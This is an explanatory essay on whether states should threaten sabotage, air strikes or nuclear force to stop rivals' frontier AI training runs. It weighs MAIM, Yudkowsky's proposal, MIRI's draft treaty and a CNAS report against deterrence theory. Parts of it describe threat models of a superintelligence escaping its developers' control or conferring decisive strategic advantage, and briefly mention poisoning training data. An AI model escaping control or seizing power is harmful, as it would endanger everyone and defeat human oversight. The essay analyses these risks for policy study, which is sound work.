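# Threatening nuclear or conventional force to deter AI development

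## What does it mean to deter AI development with military force?

Deterring AI development with military force means threatening a conventional or nuclear attack to keep a rival state from building advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The idea comes from nuclear strategy, in which governments since the 1940s have threatened retaliation to prevent attacks on themselves and their allies. AI fits this pattern awkwardly because developing it is not an attack, and the developer is usually a private company. The threatening state fears what its rival might later do with the finished system.

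### The vocabulary of threats

To deter someone is to persuade them not to act. *Coercion Theory* (Biddle, 2020), an introduction for military officers, quotes the political scientist Karl Mueller, who says the target holds back because it expects to be "worse off" if it acts than if it does not. The threat can be to hurt the target, which strategists call punishment, or to make its effort fail, which they call denial. An air strike on a computing site can do both, since it hurts the owner and stops the work.

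Compellence is the use of a threat to make someone stop or undo what they are already doing. The economist Thomas Schelling coined the word in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, and used cars to explain how it differs from deterrence. A driver who parks across the road only has to sit there, and the other driver must decide whether to collide. Making the parked car move is harder, because the other driver has to get up speed, set a deadline, make clear how far the car must go, and convince the parked driver that no second demand will follow. Biddle cites the political scientist Alexander Downes, who reviewed five studies and concluded that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time.

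Both kinds of threat depend on credibility, meaning how strongly the target believes the threatener would carry them out. Schelling observed that nobody seemed to doubt that American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that those troops would defend France. As a rough rule, he thought a state has to work to make its threats believable only when they concern something beyond its borders. A threat over a computing project on foreign soil looks like the French case, unless the threatener can convince others that its own survival depends on the outcome.

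A threat must also specify what would trigger it. Strategists call the stated act or threshold a red line. The usual way around one is salami tactics, which means advancing in steps that are each too small to justify the response. In Schelling's example, a child told not to go in the water sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. The threatener must also give the target an assurance. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener believes he won't be shot if he stops.

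A pre-emptive attack hits an enemy who is about to strike, while a preventive attack removes a danger that may arise later. Bombing a half-trained AI model would almost always be preventive, since the model cannot yet do the harm the attacker fears.

### Training runs and the buildings that house them

Developers produce an AI model through a training run, a computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. A run takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, on around 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates that training times have since grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. It puts the practical limit at about nine months, because chips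 and methods improve so quickly that a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with better ones.

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Epoch AI estimated that the run behind Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and found that the figure for leading language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. But the final run is only the last step. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into experiments and other research, and other laboratories show the same pattern. Much of what a rival might want to stop therefore happens before the run it would be watching for.

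The chips sit in data centres, and those at the frontier are warehouses or whole campuses that need as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the largest in November 2026 was a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, shared by Amazon and the AI company Anthropic. Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with an average of about 800 for the city of San Diego. Epoch AI puts the typical capital cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Such places are hard to hide, and Epoch AI's researchers find them with satellite images and building permits. It is much harder to tell from outside what the chips are doing, since one site can run many jobs at once for different users.

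Companies own most of this equipment. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of large AI computing systems, found that the private sector's share of their total capacity rose from under 40 percent in 2019 to about 80 percent in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. So when a government threatens a rival state over a training run, a company is usually conducting the run, on hardware that may belong to a second company, in a building where other customers' work is also running.

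### Why a rival might fear for its survival

The feared systems are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match human performance across a wide range of tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some strategists expect superintelligence to follow quickly after AGI, because an AI that can do AI research could help build its own successor. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed a system of mutual sabotage threats called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of such an AI, each working at 100 times human pace. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and a small early lead could become a very large one.

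Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish two degrees of advantage that a state could gain from superintelligence. With the lesser one, it could overpower its rivals in most respects, for instance through a cyberweapon that wrecks critical infrastructure, but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. With the greater one, it would escape that fear too. Nuclear peace between great powers rests on second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one, which depends on submarines and mobile launchers that the enemy cannot find. An AI that could locate them all, or run a missile defence that nothing gets through, would leave rivals at the leading state's mercy. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses the common term "decisive strategic advantage" for a position in which one state can secure the outcomes it prefers indefinitely, and warns that adversaries might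 accept even a risk of nuclear war to prevent this. Rivals might also fear that the leading state would lose control of its superintelligence, which would endanger them along with everyone else.

Others doubt that AI could do this to a nuclear power. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of essays by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not make a disarming first strike reliable. The defender can use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect key systems from networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb, while the attacker can never rehearse the operation under real conditions. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point adds that AI would help states hide weapons as well as find them.

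Fearon may well be right about the hardware, but what leaders believe matters at least as much for the study of threats. As Mueller argues in the same collection, a government that expects to lose its deterrent may attack even if the expectation is false. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, likewise think that unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. States would have little evidence to correct such beliefs. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by catching radioactive dust on paper filters, but the Modern War Institute essay predicts no equivalent for the arrival of superintelligence.

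### State A and state B

In a simple case, state A announces that it will use force if state B starts a training run above a stated size, say 10²⁸ operations. That is twenty times the Grok 4 figure, and growth at the rate Epoch measured would take a little under two years to get from one to the other. Both states have nuclear weapons, and neither stands for a particular country.

A's announcement is declaratory policy, which is what a government says publicly about when it would use force. Its red line is 10²⁸. A is practising deterrence until B begins, but compellence if it demands that B switch off chips that have already been running for six weeks. Compellence carries the extra burdens of setting deadlines and giving assurances. B can respond with salami tactics, such as stopping just short of the line or dividing the work among several runs and calling each one an experiment.

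For the threat to work, two conditions have to hold. The first concerns B, which must expect to lose more than it gains by going ahead. Let *q* be the probability, in B's estimation, that A carries out its threat, *C* the cost to B if it does, and *V* the value of the project to B. Then B holds back if

*q* × *C* > *V*.

Suppose the project is worth 100 to B and A's attack would cost it 400. B holds back if it puts the chance of an attack above 25 percent. This is the arithmetic of pure punishment, in which B keeps the benefits of the project whatever A does. The Wikipedia article *Deterrence theory* gives a fuller version that multiplies the value by the probability of success, and this brings in denial. If an attack would be certain to end the project, B enjoys its value only when A does not attack, and the condition becomes

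*q* × *C* > (1 − *q*) × *V*.

The necessary chance of attack now falls to 20 percent. The difference grows as B values the project more. If B values it at 1,000, perhaps because B believes that its own survival depends on having the model, a 400-point punishment alone would not deter B even if it were certain. Threatening an attack that would also end the project would still deter B, but only if B thought the attack more than about 71 percent likely.

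In the formula, *C* counts only the harm that B can avoid by complying, so if B expects A to attack anyway, the threat gives B no reason to comply. *q* is a belief held by B's leaders, whatever A actually plans to do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) likewise argue in *Against racing to AGI* that MAIM works only if those in charge of a project believe that continuing carries a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation.

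The second condition concerns A. When the moment comes, with B's run under way, A must prefer carrying out the threat to letting the act pass. Let *L* be what A expects to lose if B completes the run, *r* the probability that an attack would prevent that loss, and *K* the cost to A of attacking, including whatever B does in return. A prefers to attack if

*r* × *L* > *K*.

If A expects to lose 500 and an attack has an even chance of preventing that loss, attacking is worth 250 to A. It makes sense only if A would lose less than that in the fighting that follows. A can give itself more reason to attack by committing in advance. Schelling explained that governments stake their honour and reputation on a commitment so that backing down would hurt them more, and avoiding that harm adds to the value of attacking.

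The conditions are linked, because B's estimate of *q* depends largely on whether B thinks A's inequality holds. A threat can succeed even if the second condition fails, because a bluff deters as well as a sincere threat if B believes it. But A would then be relying on B to misjudge A's interests. Threatening a heavier attack does not necessarily make deterrence more likely to work, because it raises *C* but usually also invites heavier retaliation, which raises *K* and lowers *q*.

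### Sabotage, conventional strikes and nuclear use

A has so far promised only "force", which could mean three very different things that writers on the subject often conflate. Hendrycks and colleagues rank hostile acts against an AI project on an escalation ladder, which helps to distinguish the three.

Sabotage, by secret agents or cyberattack, is on the lower rungs. An insider might tamper with the training data, or hackers might quietly degrade the run so that the finished model performs poorly. Training is unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so B might never learn why its model turned out badly. Hackers could also act more openly by attacking the cooling system or a nearby power plant. Sabotage works mainly by denial, since it delays B and wastes its money. A loses little if nobody can prove who did it. But secrecy weakens deterrence, because B cannot fear what it does not know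 about. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want each side's readiness to sabotage the other to be common knowledge, even if particular operations stay secret.

A conventional strike uses missiles, aircraft or drones against the data centre or its power supply. Hendrycks and colleagues say nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, though they think such strikes would probably be unnecessary. B would lose a facility worth tens of billions of dollars, and the people inside might die. B would also know it had suffered an armed attack on its own territory, and its government would have to respond publicly.

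A does not need a nuclear weapon to destroy a building full of chips, so a nuclear threat over AI is mainly a threat of punishment, aimed at whatever B values most. Such a threat makes *C* enormous. If B can strike back, it makes *K* enormous too, and B's leaders will consider that when they estimate *q*.

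## Who has proposed threatening force over AI projects, and what exactly is threatened?

The best-known proposals for threatening force over AI come from researchers, technology executives and former officials rather than governments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), brought the idea to a wide public in a 2023 article in TIME. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published their MAIM paper in March 2025, and Hendrycks and Khoja answered its critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a draft treaty banning superintelligence. In August 2026, Jacob Stokes, a national security official under President Obama, raised the possibility of strikes on Chinese data centres in *Superpowers and AGI*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank.

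| Proposal | Who would act | What would set it off | Means | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Any superpower | A rival's bid for AI dominance, above all AI research that runs without people | Spying, sabotage, cyberattack, strikes on data centres, wider hostilities | No explicit threat, but not ruled out |
| Yudkowsky's article | States that have signed a ban | A country outside the ban building a large computing cluster | Air strike | Accepts a risk of nuclear war |
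| MIRI's draft treaty | Any party to the treaty | Work towards superintelligence in breach of the ban | Sanctions first, then cyberattack, seizure or military action | No explicit threat |
| Stokes's report (CNAS) | The United States | China coming close to AGI | Options from diplomacy and spying to bombing | Discusses conventional bombing and warns of war |

### Threats between rivals

MAIM is meant for states that do not trust each other and have signed nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues predict that a superpower would try to disable a rival's AI project if it saw the rival pulling far ahead, even without a written doctrine. They think the major powers are already in this position and want governments to recognise it, so that none begins a bid for dominance expecting to complete it. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which presented the paper to the public, advises the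 United States to make clear that any destabilising project by a rival "will provoke retaliation". The only attacks the article mentions are cyberattacks on data centres, although "retaliation" suggests punishment. The article also predicts that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin will make similar threats if an American project comes close to superintelligence.

The MAIM paper describes the trigger in two different ways. The first is an activity it calls an "intelligence recursion", which is fully autonomous AI research and development in which a large population of AIs designs the next generation. The second is a judgement by the threatener. The paper says a state can expect its project to be disabled if any rival believes the project poses an unacceptable risk. A government can decide not to start an intelligence recursion, but it has much less control over what a frightened rival believes, so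 state B in the earlier example could not be sure that holding back would keep it safe from state A.

The escalation ladder begins with espionage, since an attacker has to know what to hit. It rises through sabotage and air strikes to large attacks on many data centres and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues say that in dire circumstances states may climb "existing escalation ladders". Between nuclear-armed states, those ladders eventually lead to nuclear weapons, though Hendrycks and colleagues do not spell this out. They neither propose a nuclear threat over AI nor rule one out.

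Most of its practical advice is about limiting escalation. States should develop the ability to disrupt AI projects by cyberattack so that they need not bomb them. They should put large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, and let rivals inspect them, so that nobody destroys one that only runs a consumer chatbot. They should also agree to limit how well they protect their projects. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, but even a rumour of a buried one might alarm a rival. The model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each would stay vulnerable to the other.

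One objection to MAIM is that it involves threatening to attack a state that has not attacked. Three researchers at the RAND Corporation, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, called such threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defence for aggression. In their view, the unilateral and coercive act is the bid for total dominance, which a state could consider an act of war. They reason that no promise of good behaviour could make up for a rival's escape from nuclear deterrence. An American assurance that the system was for peaceful use would not reassure Russia, for example. Even allies would have grounds for alarm, since the project might lose control of its AI.

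They concede that few people see AI development this way today. They argue that norms will change once security officials understand the stakes, just as mutual assured destruction became accepted although it would have sounded absurd in 1930. That change would make A's threat much more credible, because threatening to bomb a foreign computing project would begin to look like threatening to defend one's own territory, which Schelling thought nobody doubts. But this is a forecast, and until it comes true most of the world would see the state that dropped the first bomb as the one that started the war. The argument also depends on superintelligence bringing dominance quickly. CNAS is more cautious about AGI, since a state would still have to apply it to particular tasks at a reasonable cost to gain wealth and military power, and that might sometimes fail.

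Hendrycks and Khoja call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) pre-emption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Strategists would usually call both preventive. The difference matters to the threatened state, which would have to accept that another state may use force against it for something it has not done and might never do.

### Enforcing a ban

Yudkowsky's proposal has a different purpose. He believes that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, including its builders, so he wants all countries, including his own, to stop frontier AI development under an international moratorium. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement broke the moratorium, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" (quoted in MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, 2025). The threat applies to any large computing cluster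 outside the agreement, whether the country building it is ahead or behind and whatever it plans to do with the system.

Yudkowsky also wrote in the article that governments should put preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to run some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs. Some readers took this as a call to use nuclear weapons on data centres, a reading he has since rejected. He described a conventional strike, and he thinks the signatories should carry it out even though the other side might respond with nuclear weapons.

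In the earlier inequalities, *V* is the value of the project to B. If B's leaders agreed with Yudkowsky, *V* would be hugely negative and nobody would need to threaten them. The threat is therefore aimed at leaders who think he is wrong, and they are also the most likely to regard an air strike as plain aggression. However, A could more easily explain why it was willing to fight, because it would believe it was facing extinction.

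*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, proposes a treaty that would allow military force against AI projects. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about one five-hundredth of the number used to train Grok 4. It would also monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a leading AI chip of 2023. Given credible evidence that someone was working towards superintelligence in breach of these rules, any party could take "protective actions", including cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military action to destroy AI hardware, even against a state that had never signed. Except in an emergency, these actions would be a last resort after trade restrictions and other peaceful pressure,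 and any force would have to be necessary and proportionate.

In theory, the threat in the MIRI draft meets several of the requirements that MAIM has trouble meeting. It sets a numerical limit, and a state that stays below it knows that its rivals have promised to do the same, which gives it the assurance that Schelling thought every threat needs. But the great powers would first have to agree. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that they would, or that they would keep their word, because armed forces want the capabilities that a moratorium would forbid. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged," they write. They hope that mutual threats will push states into accepting inspections, and that this can lead to an enforceable agreement. The MIRI draft starts with the agreement and reserves force for those who break it. Both schemes require states to be willing to bomb data centres,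 and neither could work for long if rivals stopped believing that they were.

### Preparing to strike without announcing it

Stokes's CNAS report assumes that AGI is close or already here and follows the choices facing Washington and Beijing through four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, one has it, and both have it. One of its nine recommendations is that American policymakers hold an exercise to work out at what point they would step in to keep China from building AGI, and by what means. Another is that they prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China builds it first.

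*Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a report in which Stokes writes that a "laggard state" could sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or cyberattack, and that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Stokes also notes that data centres "can be bombed with conventional munitions", but he does not recommend bombing them. He describes military strikes as the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war, according to the French technology site Developpez.com in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*.

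Holding an exercise stops short of making a threat. It would help American officials learn what they were prepared to do and what intelligence they would need first. It would deter China only if Chinese leaders learned of the plan and could tell what would trigger it. The second condition is harder to meet, since CNAS warns that the emergence of AGI may be neither discrete nor observable. Chinese planners who read that American experts are discussing strikes might conclude that the danger of an attack has risen, without learning how to reduce it. They might then hide or harden their data centres, or speed up their AI work.

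### Can anyone see the line being crossed?

The most common objection to MAIM is that nobody can say exactly what is forbidden or tell when someone has done it. MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, three of which concern the red line. The rival must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing the line, the side making the threat must be able to monitor the line, and both sides must understand where it is.

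An intelligence recursion does badly on all three. It comes so late that, by the time thousands of AIs are doing research on their own, the threatener may have little time to notice, decide and act. It also has no clear beginning, because AI tools speed up human researchers a little more each year, which invites salami tactics. A government cannot simply move the line back to the training of any model that could do such research, because AI abilities tend to improve together, and a model trained to be a better programmer will probably be a better AI researcher as well. A foreign intelligence service also has to judge a model's abilities from a distance, when even the developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do and often extend its abilities after training with new tools or further instruction.

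Other critics worry about how states will act on incomplete information. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold points out that a sudden jump in capability could catch a government off guard. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who research AI policy, think a state is much less certain to attack a rival's AI project than to retaliate against a nuclear strike, and that the victim of an attack on an AI project might not know who was responsible. They also question whether the United States or China could gain a decisive lead when the two are only months apart.

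Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, so it is unfair to blame MAIM for them. They accept that a lead of a few months could become decisive once AI research runs at machine speed, but say most projections put the time from the start of a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would leave rivals time to act. In their view, it does not matter whether the sabotaged state can identify the saboteur, because the purpose is to stop the project, not to retaliate. They also argue that a red line can work without being precise. American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid.

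I find this example less helpful to them than it looks.

The American threat is vague about how bad an attack has to be, but everyone would know that an attack had happened, because a blackout is unmistakable. With AI research, A may not know whether B has crossed the line, and B may not know either. A vague line also makes B less sure that it will be safe if it complies. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would not work, and they expect regular talks between governments to clarify the lines over time. If talks fail, an early act of sabotage can show the rival that it has gone too far, but only if the rival notices the sabotage and correctly guesses its purpose. That is difficult when the saboteur is anonymous and the damage looks like a software fault.

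MIRI also argues that the plan is circular. In the MAIM paper, the threat of attack is supposed to give states leverage to demand inspections. But the threat carries little weight unless states can already detect a forbidden project, which is the purpose of the inspections. Espionage offers a partial solution. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax. Spies might well learn that a company was preparing to automate its research, but it is much less certain that they could prove it to a government deciding on an air strike.

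MIRI suggests drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Satellites can see buildings of that size. But states would give up many of the benefits of advanced AI along with the dangers, and the threat would become harder to believe for a different reason. A new data centre is a long way from a superintelligence, so in the earlier inequality A expects to lose much less if B merely finishes a building. This makes *L* smaller and gives A less reason to fight. A threatener therefore has to choose between a line it can see and one it would obviously go to war over. A treaty could ease the problem by making it a broken promise to cross the early line, but only among states that have signed.

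### How much would an attack have to destroy?

Even if A sees the violation and decides to act, MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than slow B down. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, and if something goes wrong they can go back to a copy saved before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips are spread across more sites and owners than those centrifuges were, and operators who noticed an attack could turn off the power. In tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but both sides continued at a slower pace. Even unrestricted sabotage or military strikes did not halt AI development in any of these games, though MIRI acknowledges that a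 few games prove little.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that a country's AI effort is spread over hundreds of sites, and that neither the United States nor China could destroy them all without using nuclear weapons. If they are right, a conventional threat to end a rival's AI programme is partly a bluff, and the country making it would have to either threaten less damage or threaten a nuclear attack.

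How much this matters depends on what A is trying to stop. The largest training runs need enormous clusters that only a few sites can house, and A could wreck one of those sites with conventional missiles. The run would stop, but the company would still have its researchers, its methods and probably a recent copy of the model somewhere else, so it could start again on other machines. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier development needs hardware worth billions of dollars in places that are hard to hide or bury. They add that the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A strike combined with a blockade might therefore delay B substantially. To halt the project for good, A would have to keep striking as B rebuilt, and B would be fighting back by then.

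Delay may be enough for MAIM's defenders, who want to hold off superintelligence for some years while states work out something better, but it is less clear that the prospect of delay would deter anyone. Rehman and his co-authors observe that a state loses essentially as much by giving up an AI project as by having it destroyed. In the earlier example, the condition for denial was *q* × *C* > (1 − *q*) × *V*, where *C* is the harm B avoids by complying. If an attack would harm B only by destroying the project, *C* is zero, because B loses the project either way. B would then go ahead unless it were certain of being attacked, since going ahead gives it a chance of success.

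The objection is somewhat overstated, because a state that is bombed loses its data centres as well as the project, while a state that complies can use them for other work. But even a large extra loss may be small compared with the value of the project. If B values the project at 100 and the extra damage at 20, it holds back only if it thinks the chance of an attack is above about 83 percent. If it values the project at 1,000 because it fears for its survival, the threshold rises to 98 percent.

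Hendrycks and Khoja respond by lowering the standard for success. They argue that even a determined rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research. Threats against the riskiest methods might lead it to use safer ones. And if it ignored every warning, other states would know that its intentions were hostile and could consider "sober next steps". These effects would be real, but making a project more expensive is not the same as deterring it, and the next steps presumably involve more force. Hendrycks and Khoja do not believe that a state would continue in the face of such a response, but for the reasons above, that depends on how much it has at stake.

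MIRI concludes that MAIM would probably need threats of broader punishment, against assets outside the AI project, to outweigh gains of this size. A government that chose broader punishment would be threatening B's ports, armed forces or cities to stop an AI project, and it would have to persuade B that it was willing to start a war over that project. Some RAND researchers would rather rely less on threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want states to prepare to withstand the arrival of a rival's AGI.

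## Can a threat in one domain deter an act in another?

A government that threatened a rival's ports or cities over an AI project would be attempting what researchers call cross-domain deterrence. *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Lindsay and Gartzke, 2016) defines this as using threats of one type to discourage behaviour of another type, such as threatening economic sanctions or a military strike in response to a cyberattack. Most of the research concerns attacks on satellites and computer networks, so it applies to AI development only by analogy.

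### The trouble with answering in kind

*Cross-domain deterrence* (2019), edited by Lindsay and Gartzke, traces the concept of cross-domain deterrence to near the end of George W. Bush's presidency, when American officials and commanders faced new threats to military systems in space and cyberspace. China showed in 2007 that it could attack satellites in low orbit. Mallory writes in *New Challenges in Cross-Domain Deterrence* (RAND, 2018) that Russia's 2008 war with Georgia was the first conventional war in which an attacker also launched cyberattacks.

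The United States could not easily threaten to shoot down a rival's satellites in return. Its armed forces relied on satellites more than its rivals' forces did, so it would lose more if each side shot down the other's. It had a similar problem with computers. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider, writing for the politics site Good Authority, point out that a country like North Korea depends far less on digital systems than the United States does. They add that nobody can be sure what a cyberweapon will do until someone uses it. A threat to retaliate by other means avoids both difficulties.

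The Pentagon recognises five domains: land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Researchers have disagreed about how much the list matters. At UC San Diego's *Cross-Domain Deterrence Workshop* (2014), some participants thought classical deterrence already covered cross-domain deterrence, while others traced the idea to the new military technologies of the 19th century. The university's research programme also counts sanctions and movements of people as means of coercion. AI development fits this broader version better, since a training run takes place in a building on land but is a commercial activity, not a military one.

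### More ways to respond, and less agreement on what they mean

A state that can respond in any domain can choose the one where its rival is weakest. Mallory, for example, suggests deterring attacks on American satellites by threatening the systems that authoritarian governments use to control what their citizens read and watch. Such a government might care more about those systems than about its own satellites.

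But a wide choice of responses makes a threat to use the most extreme one harder to believe. If state A could respond to state B's training run with sanctions, a chip embargo or a cyberattack, B has little reason to expect missiles first. In *Cross-Domain Deterrence in American Foreign Policy*, a chapter of the 2019 volume, Nacht, Schuster and Uribe compare cases including the Korean War, the Cuban Missile Crisis and Stuxnet, and find that the United States generally began by responding only in the domain where a crisis had started and moved into others later. A government with the same habit would probably try trade restrictions and cyberattacks against a rival's AI project long before it considered bombing.

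Crossing domains also makes it harder to say what counts as an equal response. If B sinks a ship and A sinks one in return, both can see that A has matched the attack, but nobody knows how many ships a satellite is worth. Mallory proposes matching the effects of the attack instead. If an attacker blinds American satellites, the United States could bomb the attacker's radars and command posts, which would blind it too. He concedes that these strikes would kill people and that the other side would probably see them as escalation. He therefore wants American doctrine and military exercises to convince rivals in advance that such retaliation is inevitable and not meant to escalate. That would be hard to convey through exercises, and Lewis warns in *Cross-Domain Deterrence and Credible Threats* that opponents may misinterpret a deterrent threat.

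Different weapons also suit different purposes, which is the main theme of *Elements of deterrence* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2024). Its chapter titles associate land forces with presence and credibility, sea forces with manoeuvre and uncertainty, and cyberspace with deception. Troops stationed on a border show that a government is prepared to fight, because it cannot quickly pull them out. A fleet can go almost anywhere, but it shows less commitment because it can easily leave. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that in deterrence "all good things do not go together", so a state may have to choose between showing its resolve and keeping its best weapons secret.

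It is hard to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage. As an article in War on the Rocks explains, a cyberweapon often loses its value once the target learns about it, because the target can repair the weakness. A could convince B that it was able to ruin a training run by showing how, but B would then fix the problem. A government can test a missile publicly, by contrast, and still use the same kind later. Everyone knows that nuclear weapons work, so any doubts B had would be about whether A would dare to use them.

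### Lines that both sides recognise

Mallory imagines a conflict that begins with online trolling, moves through proxy fighters, terrorism, the blinding of satellites, conventional war and cyberattacks on infrastructure, and ends in nuclear war. Each domain has thresholds at which the violence becomes more serious, but the two sides can skip some and move into another domain. A threshold restrains them only if both recognise it and think that crossing it would change the conflict.

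The best-known threshold separates conventional from nuclear war. Strategists call it a firebreak, after the strips of cleared land that stop forest fires from spreading. A government can define it by means, so that any use of a nuclear weapon crosses it, however small, or by effects, so that a conventional attack can cross it by doing enough damage. *Nuclear Operations and Counter-Homeland Conventional Warfare* (2021) argues that this choice, together with a government's guess about its enemy's threshold, strongly affects whether it will risk conventional strikes on a nuclear-armed enemy's homeland. If A defines the threshold by means and B defines it by effects, A may consider a conventional missile attack on B's data centres safely below the threshold, while B may think the attack has crossed it, because B believes it has just lost its best chance of surviving as a great power.

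Recent wars have strained these thresholds. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, cites the wars in Ukraine and Iran and the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan as examples of operations that cross domains, and it expects conventional and nuclear forces to become more entangled. In Operation Spider Web, Ukraine used smuggled drones to hit Russian bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with a nuclear weapon, but nobody outside the Kremlin knows how much more it would have taken to provoke a nuclear response.

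### What would voters retaliate for?

Kreps and Schneider tested whether Americans judge an attack by its means or its effects. They recruited almost 1,100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market, and had each read about a cyberattack, a conventional air strike or a nuclear attack on critical American infrastructure. The scenarios also varied in the harm done. The means clearly affected support for retaliation. When an attack killed thousands of Americans, 42 percent supported air strikes in response if it was a cyberattack, 55 percent if it was conventional and 62 percent if it was nuclear.

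The reason is less clear. Kreps and Schneider suggest that people may find a deadly cyberattack hard to imagine, that the culprit is harder to identify, or that the attack seems less frightening without explosions. But *Responding to Uncertainty* notes that people react psychologically to cyber terrorism in much the same way as to conventional terrorism, which makes the difference in support puzzling. In some other surveys, Americans have been willing to escalate as the deaths and damage from a cyberattack mount, so the difference may shrink if the harm is severe enough.

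Kreps and Schneider conclude that threatening a nuclear response to a cyberattack would fail to deter, because the public would see the response as excessive. That conclusion is too strong, because an American president can order a nuclear strike without asking the public, and foreign governments know this. But public opinion still has some influence. *Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) cites experiments in which politicians changed their views after seeing opinion data, and in which public opposition made military officers wary of recommending force.

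Their own experiment was about the weapons a state uses, rather than those used against it. In January 2023 they asked 1,046 American adults about military strikes that varied at random in expected civilian deaths, effectiveness and type of weapon. Civilian deaths had the largest effect on support. But people also firmly ranked the weapons, preferring cyberattacks, then conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons, in that order. They often chose a weapon they preferred even when another was more effective or killed fewer people. Someone who approved of hacking a foreign data centre might well object to bombing it, and would be even more likely to object to a nuclear threat.

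This aversion can weaken, however. In survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, Post, Västfjäll and colleagues (2026) found that opponents of nuclear weapons became more willing to accept their use as the expected number of American military deaths rose. People appalled by a nuclear strike that would kill thousands of civilians could come to support it as a "lesser evil" if the alternative was an attack that would kill millions. A government that believed superintelligence might kill everyone could tell its citizens that the alternative to a strike was even worse. But the citizens would first have to believe the forecast, whereas participants in the experiments only had to accept the scenario they were given.

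Americans may not be typical either. *Testing the Firebreak* (2026) reports survey experiments run simultaneously in India and Pakistan on smaller, "low-yield" nuclear weapons. Many people in both countries were willing to answer a low-yield strike with nuclear weapons, and many were willing to use them first in an escalating crisis. But India and Pakistan have fought several wars over territory, and a dispute over computing might not arouse the same feelings.

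### What would decision-makers do?

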